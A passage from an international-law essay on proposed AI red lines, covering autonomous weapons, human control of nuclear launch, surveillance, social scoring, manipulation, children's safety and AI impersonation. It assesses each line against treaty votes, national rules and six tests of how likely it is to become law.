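A limit on self-improvement would depend mainly on the United States and China, but two proposed red lines on military AI involve more governments. One would restrict weapons that choose their own targets, which many armies are developing or already using. The other would forbid AI systems from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, which only nine states have. Diplomats have spent more than ten years on autonomous weapons and much less time on nuclear launch, but the nuclear line probably has better prospects.

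### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty they also used to ban blinding lasers. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft from the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still meets this description if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand or an army uses it only to destroy equipment.

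According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks explained that a weapon sent after a whole class of targets is autonomous if the system itself selects which members of the class to attack. A drone that searches an area for tanks and picks one to hit would therefore be autonomous, while a missile that a soldier aims at one particular tank would not. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons in September 2026.

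Hardly anyone wants to ban all autonomous weapons. For more than forty years, warships have carried guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, because a sailor would react too slowly. Most proposals therefore prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

The UN and the ICRC want to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC has proposed human supervision and limits on the kinds of target and on where and how long a weapon operates. A ship's defensive gun could satisfy these rules, but a drone that hunted soldiers would be illegal however accurate it was.

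Many governments would ban only autonomous weapons that nobody could use without breaking the existing laws of war, which already forbid armies to use them. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be a new rule. Soldiers may lawfully shoot enemy soldiers, and the ban would stop them from letting a machine decide whom to shoot.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) records the 2025 vote. The 2026 figures come from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) and are for the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes before the full Assembly.

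| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 (committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Only Russia and Belarus opposed all four resolutions. The United States voted for the first two and against the last two. China abstained in 2025.

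These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. In 2025 the Assembly also voted on individual paragraphs, and the one on future negotiations got 138 votes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Fewer states took part in the paragraph votes, but less contentious paragraphs still got about 150. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, JURIST reports.

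In December 2024, the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI in general, Resolution 79/239, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it. The resolution affirms that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life, from design to use. It bans nothing, but it makes it harder for a government to argue that AI is too new for existing law to cover.

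The United States, which had supported Resolution 79/239, voted against its successor in 2025, as did Israel and Burundi, but it still passed by 167 votes to 5. Russia and the United States nonetheless argue in Geneva that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and they use this as a reason not to write a treaty.

### How the Geneva conference ended

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. Before the one in November 2026, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador about to chair one of its committees, proposed negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2028. Seven countries from different regions wanted a draft in 2027. UN secretary-general António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

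The CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), which is sympathetic to a treaty, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, but supporters then made one concession after another to win over Russia and the United States. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still promised to negotiate prohibitions and restrictions, but these no longer had to be binding. Russia rejected this too. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

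Government experts have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said a treaty at least "remains a possibility". Drafting provisions will make governments show what they could accept, but Russia and the United States can still block any binding result.

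### Large majorities and the states that object

Even 163 votes do not make a ban on autonomous weapons customary law. The resolutions call for work on new rules rather than stating that these weapons are illegal, which implies that the law does not yet contain such rules. The opponents include some of the main producers and users of military drones, which are specially affected states. Countries whose people are most exposed to drone attacks could claim the same status, but their support for a rule would not cancel the producers' objections.

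How armies use these weapons is harder to establish. Deen reports the growing use of autonomous weapons, mainly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere, but many drones that people call autonomous would not meet the Geneva definition. In Ukraine, for example, both sides use drones that lock on to a target chosen by a human operator and finish the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. Some developers say their drones can also search for targets themselves, but the wreckage rarely shows whether a drone did so.

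UN investigators reported in 2021 that one side in Libya's conflict had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. The report did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself, and the manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack.

The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, and that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds checking a name. The army denied that AI chose its targets. If the report is right, people approved each strike, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied, even though officers sometimes barely checked the targets.

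In August 2026 Guterres and the ICRC's president warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. They evidently thought armies had not yet crossed it, or at least not openly. But any restraint may come from distrust of the technology rather than a sense of legal duty.

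Russia and the United States might accept a weaker rule, such as a requirement that a human commander be able to answer for every attack. If both joined a consensus on such a text in 2028, even a non-binding one, their agreement would be better evidence of what the main military powers accept as law than a strict treaty without them.

### Whether existing law is enough

The laws of war already restrict every weapon. Armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that join it to check whether a new weapon would be illegal. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons conclude that existing law already prohibits any that cannot meet these rules, and that the rest should be allowed. They add that a machine does not panic or take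 revenge, so a ban might deprive armies of weapons that would kill fewer civilians.

Supporters of a treaty reply that these rules assume a person is making a judgement. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when or where. A commander without that knowledge can hardly weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage. If the weapon kills a family, a court cannot punish the machine and may be unable to convict the commander, who did not intend or foresee the deaths. Governments also conduct most of their weapon reviews in secret and by their own standards.

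A commander could deal with much of this by using the weapon only in a small area, for a short time and far from civilians, and opponents of a new treaty can fairly say that the existing duty of precaution requires this. But armies disagree about how small the area and how short the time should be, which is a good reason to write the limits down. If the opponents are right that the law already requires human judgement, a treaty requiring it would add little to their obligations. Their argument is weakest against those regulations and stronger against a complete ban on targeting people, because existing law contains no such ban.

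### The Martens clause

Some campaigners think existing law contains a red line. In 1899 Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, persuaded the Hague peace conference to declare that, where no treaty applies, people remain under the protection of the laws of humanity and the requirements of public conscience. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions repeats this with the phrase "the dictates of public conscience".

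*Heed the Call*, a 2018 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, argues that the clause covers autonomous weapons because no treaty deals with them specifically. In the report's view, humanity requires compassion and respect for life, which a machine cannot have. It also argues that the public conscience rejects such weapons, citing opinion polls and the views of religious leaders, scientists and many governments. More recent polls are consistent with the claim about public conscience. Løvold reports that in a survey published in October 2026, 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, and that the results in France and Germany were similar.

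The survey asked about controlling autonomous weapons, not prohibiting them, and it involved the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to accept such weapons when they learned that other countries or groups might develop them. If public conscience depends that much on what an enemy is doing, it is a poor basis for a ban that has to hold in wartime.

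Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. On a narrow reading, it confirms that customary law still protects people where no treaty applies, so anyone relying on the clause must point to a customary rule. On a broad reading, public conscience can make a weapon illegal by itself. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with new military technology, but found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons. That result is hard to reconcile with the broad reading.

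The broad reading is even harder to apply because people's values differ. Many people feel that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. Others think that a soldier killed by a drone suffers no greater wrong than one killed by an artillery shell fired from thirty kilometres away. The clause does not settle this disagreement and cannot replace a rule, but it gives governments a reason to write one and to interpret doubtful cases in favour of the victims.

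### The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so jointly with the United States. The promise was soft law, since each government published its own account of the meeting and they signed no agreement.

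In a joint paper for the 2022 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States had already promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their promise goes further than the Lima statement because it also covers the information leaders receive. But they described it as "long-standing policy", which suggests they did not think the law required it.

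Russia has been less explicit. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president but contains no commitment to keep AI out of that decision. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system built to order retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. According to most accounts, Soviet planners considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

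North Korea comes closest to rejecting the principle. A law it passed in 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This may mean that officers have standing orders, not that a computer would launch the missiles.

In 2025 the General Assembly tried to turn the promise into a general demand. It passed a resolution, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), that demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The other three nuclear powers, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

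Britain, France and the United States therefore voted against a principle they had announced themselves. They probably objected to other parts of the resolution. It covers whole communications systems as well as the decision to launch, and it presents human control as a temporary measure until all nuclear weapons are eliminated. Nuclear powers also dislike taking instructions on their arsenals from states without nuclear weapons. Still, the vote makes it hard to argue that these governments regard human control as a legal duty.

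New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, so the two largest nuclear powers now have fewer formal limits on their arsenals than when Biden and Xi met. The AI dialogue that Donald Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would be an obvious place to repeat the Lima promise. If Trump repeated it, other governments would know that it still held after a change of president.

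### How the nuclear line could harden without a treaty

Every nuclear power has reason to fear a launch by another country's faulty software. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Americans had as much reason as Russians to be glad that a person was there to doubt the computer. Leaders also have a selfish motive for keeping the decision, since even a dictator who cares nothing for foreign lives is unlikely to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without him.

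Requiring human control is also compatible with nuclear deterrence, unlike the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A government can promise that a person will make any decision to launch while keeping all its warheads and still threatening to use them.

The nine nuclear-armed states could create a binding rule without a treaty, because customary law can form within a limited group whose members all accept the rule. Each could put the rule in its own doctrine or law, describe it as an obligation to the others, and protest if one of them broke it. Congress took a small step in this direction in December 2024, when it adopted a policy that AI must not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That is only national policy, however. One refusal, most likely from North Korea, would prevent a rule from binding all nine states, but a rule among the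 other eight would still remove most of the danger.

Fear can also push governments towards automation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. In 2019 two American defence analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued for a similar automated system because new missiles were leaving a president too little time to decide. Few officials have supported the idea, but it would become more attractive if warning times kept shrinking.

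### Why human control is hard to check

A missile silo looks the same from a satellite whether a person or a computer controls it. Inspectors would have to examine the command system itself, and no nuclear power would let them, because they might learn how to disable it. A government could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left.

Even an honest government might keep a human in charge in name only. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data, reports an attack with 98 percent confidence and recommends a response, and the president has six minutes to decide. The government keeps to the Lima statement because the president makes the decision, but if nobody can check the system's reasoning in that time, the system has largely determined the outcome. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent twenty seconds on each name had similarly limited control.

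A state that automated its nuclear retaliation might reveal that it had done so, because an automatic threat deters only an enemy that knows about it. But the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter retaliation system secret from the Americans for years.

Nuclear powers could make the promise easier to trust by describing their launch procedures to each other, including how many people must act before a launch and whether leaders get a warning from a second source that does not use AI. These descriptions could be false, but officers, parliaments and allies could use them to demand that a government follow the procedures it described.

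### The six tests applied

| Test | Autonomous weapons that target people | AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Partly: a definition exists, but states disagree about what to prohibit | Yes for a ban on AI launch orders; partly for "human control" |
| Visible | No: the same drone may work with or without an operator | No |
| Cheap to keep | No: autonomy helps when an enemy jams radio links | Yes, unless leaders fear losing the ability to retaliate |
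| Several grounds | Yes | Yes |
| Existing duty | Partly: the laws of war apply but allow attacks on soldiers | Partly: the laws of war apply, but human control is only policy |
| No steady objection | No | Partly: six nuclear powers opposed the UN resolution, but not necessarily the principle |

The clearest difference between the two red lines is how much military advantage a state gives up by accepting them. An army that keeps a person in charge of every drone may lose to one that does not, and the war in Ukraine has made this clearer every year. The red line on targeting people is therefore in much the same position as the landmine ban. A large group of states could adopt it in a treaty of their own, but Russia and the United States would stay outside, and members that felt threatened might later leave.

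The nuclear powers lose almost nothing by promising that a person will decide whether to launch. This promise would be more likely to become law if worded as a prohibition, such as "No AI system may order or carry out a nuclear launch without a decision by a human leader". A government could then break the rule only by doing something definite, which a defector or a leaked document could reveal. The promise to keep humans in control of the information leaders receive is at least as important, but it would probably have to remain a policy until governments agree on what it requires.

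## Mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulation and impersonation

Unlike a promise to keep a person in charge of nuclear missiles, red lines on surveillance and social scoring would limit how a government treats its own citizens. Governments disagree deeply about how much power a state should have over its people. Agreement on red lines that protect children, or that stop AI systems from passing as human, depends much less on resolving that dispute.

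No global text defines these practices. In ordinary usage, mass surveillance means watching large numbers of people without grounds to suspect each of them. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them better or worse because of it. Manipulation means steering people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. Impersonation here means an AI system passing as a human.

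### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) states in paragraph 26 that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It defines neither term, and it recommends that governments apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis". Another paragraph allows governments to limit human rights if the limits are lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate. A government that has installed cameras throughout its cities can therefore argue that they are a proportionate way to prevent crime and do not count as mass surveillance.

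The United States, which had left UNESCO in 2018, was not among the 193 members that adopted the text. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman for the guidelines, called the forbidden technologies invasive but did not name any country that used them, according to South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that week that some of the adopting states were already known for such surveillance.

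### What governments do at home

China, the usual example of social scoring, has no single national score for each citizen. Its social credit system is mostly a collection of records and blacklists, many of them about businesses. The best-known penalty bars people who ignore court judgments, usually by not paying debts, from buying plane tickets. In March 2025 the State Council published a guideline with 23 measures for extending the system to "all types of entities" under unified rules. The state also issues an official list of punishments for dishonest acts, and rules on how people and companies can repair their records took effect in April 2026, according to the law firm CMS. Economic planners have promised to keep private information out of credit evaluations, Beijing Review reports.

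Surveillance in China goes much further. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police in Xinjiang, a region with a large Muslim population, used software that combined many kinds of personal data to flag people for investigation. The Chinese government describes its policies there as a response to terrorism.

Democracies watch large numbers of people too. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that an American intelligence agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls, and Congress ended that programme two years later. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's old system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the right to privacy because it lacked enough safeguards. The court accepted that bulk interception could be lawful with sufficient safeguards. Police in London use live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a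 list of wanted people.

These practices differ from those in Xinjiang because journalists can expose them and courts can stop them. They still make it hard for a democratic government to accept a flat ban on mass surveillance unless it is sure the ban does not cover its own police and intelligence agencies.

### What the UNESCO vote shows

The Recommendation is very weak evidence that states accept these bans as law. It uses the words "should" and "voluntary", and a state that believed it was already legally bound would have had little reason to agree to either.

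A better explanation for the adoption is that governments agreed out of politeness. A government that planned to keep watching its citizens lost nothing by joining a consensus that named no offenders and carried no penalty, while opposing it would have been embarrassing.

Governments' actions since then suggest that they also attach different meanings to the same words. Chinese planners describe their system as credit regulation, and European governments describe facial recognition as targeted policing. Hardly any government defends "social scoring" or "mass surveillance" under those names. Rawls's overlapping consensus requires people to support the same rule for different reasons, but these governments may not be supporting the same rule.

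The label still has some use because critics can quote the Recommendation at a government that adopted it. But if the government denies the charge, its denial does not strengthen a customary rule the way a denial of using poison gas would, because there is no legal rule for it to deny breaking.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU has written similar bans into binding law, which required defining them. Article 5 of its AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, has applied since February 2025. It forbids AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personality if the score leads to them being treated worse in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

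A bank may therefore score loan applicants on how they repaid earlier loans, but a city may not use AI to refuse people housing because they argue with their neighbours online. The act's preamble protects lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose. China's ban on air travel for debtors punishes people in an unrelated setting, but it would probably fall outside the definition if a court, rather than an AI system, put them on the list.

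The rule on manipulation covers subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques only if they seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Proving all three conditions for a single chatbot conversation would be difficult.

For the police, Article 5 works more like a licence than a red line. It forbids them to identify people in public places by their faces or other biometric data in real time, except for three purposes:

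- to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life
- to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A judge or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data. Each member country decides whether to allow any of this. The act does not apply to systems used only for national security. Article 5 unconditionally bans using AI to build a facial recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.

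In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many duties for high-risk systems but left the existing bans in Article 5 unchanged. It also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission had not proposed either ban. The Council, which represents member governments, put both into its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament included a similar ban focused on non-consensual intimate content, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Both bans have applied since 2 December (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*).

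A company breaks even these bans only if it sells a system designed to make such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and will foreseeably make them without much tampering. A developer is not in breach if someone defeats its good safeguards. The experts in London discussed a stricter rule, under which a publicly deployed system must not be able to produce such material.

### Privacy and the word "arbitrary"

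Supporters of a surveillance ban can build on an existing legal duty. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, protects everyone from "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy. The United States has joined the Covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

Interference is unlawful if national law does not permit it. The word "arbitrary" adds a second test, so a government cannot escape the duty by passing a law that allows it to spy on everyone. The UN committee that oversees the Covenant said in 1988 that even lawful interference must be reasonable in the circumstances, and it later interpreted "reasonable" to mean necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

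To decide what is proportionate, a government has to weigh privacy against public order, and people with different values weigh them differently. Suppose a network of cameras halves street crime in a city but also records who attends every protest. Two officials who sincerely accept Article 17 as law may still disagree about whether the network is proportionate, because one thinks that order makes all other goods possible and the other thinks that citizens must be able to oppose the government unobserved.

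The ban on torture does not allow this kind of argument, because no benefit can justify torture. A red line on mass surveillance would also have to rule out weighing its benefits against privacy, so it would add a new rule to the right to privacy rather than merely apply the existing one.

States might avoid this problem with a narrower line that forbids AI systems from selecting people for surveillance because of their ethnicity. The prohibition of racial discrimination is already on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms, and no proportionality test would excuse such selection. Accused governments would deny it, and outsiders would need access to the software to prove them wrong, but both sides would be arguing about the same rule.

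### AI-made child sexual abuse material

People can oppose child sexual abuse material whatever their views on privacy or the power of the state. An optional protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 2000, requires its members to criminalize producing and distributing such material. It covers representations of children "by whatever means", and both the United States and China have joined it.

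An AI-generated sexual image of a real child clearly falls within those words. Whether they cover an image of a child who does not exist is more disputed. The US Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on such images in 2002 on free speech grounds, although American law still punishes obscene ones. The UN cybercrime convention of 2024 lets states limit the offence to material showing existing people. EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement in 2026 to criminalise AI-generated abuse material, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*.

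At their June 2026 summit in France, G7 leaders issued a statement on protecting minors, which the Canadian prime minister's office published. It calls the prohibition of this material, and of grooming and sexual extortion, "a non-negotiable principle" in developing and deploying AI, terms G7 leaders rarely use about the technology. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement. It is soft law, and the leaders promised to prohibit the material "in accordance with national circumstances and legal frameworks", so each country can settle the dispute about invented children for itself.

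The American signature matters because the United States has opposed so much else. A month earlier, G7 technology ministers agreed on principles for protecting children online despite disagreeing about AI's effect on the environment (CP24, *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*, 2026).

Governments also have a reason to want other countries to act. Schwab and colleagues point out that a developer's training choices determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children, but people may then produce them wherever the model is available. Their count of 127 national prohibitions includes the EU's.

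### Chatbots that harm children

China has some of the most detailed rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains each article. Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Providers must not encourage emotional dependence or use emotional manipulation to push users into harmful decisions. If they detect a risk of suicide, they must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

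Singer and Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, saw the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy, which began with controlling what people read online. The draft keeps that older purpose, since the article that forbids emotional manipulation also forbids content that incites subversion or violates "socialist core values". A Chinese regulator could regard both bans as protecting users from harmful influence, while an American one would call the second censorship. States negotiating a worldwide ban on manipulation would immediately face this disagreement.

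New York and California had already passed laws on companion chatbots. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin Yanyan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai compares them with the Chinese draft. In her account, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let adults decide what relationships they want with it, and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and aims to protect their place in a network of real relationships. Yet some of the resulting duties are nearly the same. New York requires a reminder every three hours that the companion is not human, and China requires a reminder about usage time every two hours. This overlap is much better evidence of agreement without shared values than the UNESCO vote, because each government has imposed the duty on its own companies.

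It is not yet evidence of custom, since none of these governments has claimed that international law required it. The G7 leaders were also much less strict about chatbots than about abuse material. They called it "important" for providers to adopt safe default settings and parental controls, but did not forbid anything. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that UN secretary-general António Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge in July, but a pledge would also be voluntary.

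### AI posing as a human

Rules against impersonation have spread across political systems as well. UNESCO recommends that people be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system. Under EU transparency rules that took effect in August 2026, providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious. China requires companion services to tell users that they are interacting with AI, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

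A liberal can support such a rule because people need the truth to make their own choices, a Confucian because trust depends on sincerity, and a police state because it wants to know who is speaking. Honest companies lose little by complying. Governments are more likely to want exceptions for themselves. The EU exempts some systems that the law authorizes for fighting crime, and intelligence services that run fake accounts abroad are unlikely to disclose that a machine is writing the messages. A red line that bound companies but exempted covert state operations would be easier to agree on, but it would miss some of the most harmful deception.

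### The case for keeping the harder lines

Human rights advocates object to limiting the list to bans that every government will sign. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) argues that surveillance, scoring and manipulation are already harming people, and that banning them would apply existing human rights law without creating new obligations. If a universal list covered only future catastrophes, it would not protect people whom governments are watching and punishing now. It might also suggest that those practices were tolerable. Supporters of a total ban on cloning had the same fear about a partial ban.

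The advocates can point to earlier success. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, say a 2019 appeal by the UN's human rights chief influenced UNESCO's text. They also cite a UN resolution, backed by the United States, that called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. But the resolution let each government decide which systems those were.

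Existing law allows some interference with privacy, while the advocates want to rule out whole surveillance practices, so the claim that no new obligation is needed is too strong here. The advocates' moral point is harder to answer, because campaigners against apartheid would not have won a universal ban if they had asked only for what South Africa would accept.

Putting surveillance into a universal AI treaty could hurt the people it was meant to help. Negotiators would probably have to define "mass surveillance" so narrowly that current practice would be legal, because the states that conduct most of it would not sign otherwise. Those states could then cite the treaty in their defence. Victims would do better with a strict agreement among fewer states, along with court cases under the privacy treaties. A treaty on catastrophic risks could include a clause, as UNESCO's Recommendation already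 does, stating that it authorizes nothing human rights law forbids.

### The six tests applied

| Proposed line | Clear | Visible | Cheap to keep | Several grounds | Existing duty | No steady objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly: privacy, subject to weighing | Partly: few reject the words, many continue the practice |
| Social scoring | Partly: the EU has a definition | Partly | Yes, for most states | Partly | Partly | Partly |
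| Manipulation | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly: fraud and consumer law | Partly |
| Chatbots harming children | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly: general duties to protect children | Yes, so far |
| AI posing as a human | Yes, for companies | Partly | Yes, except for covert operations | Yes | Partly: fraud and consumer law | Yes, so far |
| AI-made child sexual abuse material | Yes for real children; disputed for invented ones | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the central ban |

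Mass surveillance is the hardest to ban because the governments that would have to give it up rely on it, some to catch criminals and others to stay in power. Social scoring is easier to renounce because few governments would describe anything they do as social scoring, but a ban would change little if each kept its own definition.

The red line on AI-made child sexual abuse material has the best prospects, and it could start from the protocol that both the United States and China have joined. Members could agree that "by whatever means" includes AI, at least for images of real children, and that developers must take steps to prevent their models from producing such images. To check that developers comply, governments would first have to authorize some people to test the models, as Britain proposed to do in November 2025, because in many countries a tester who got a model to produce such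 an image would be committing a crime.
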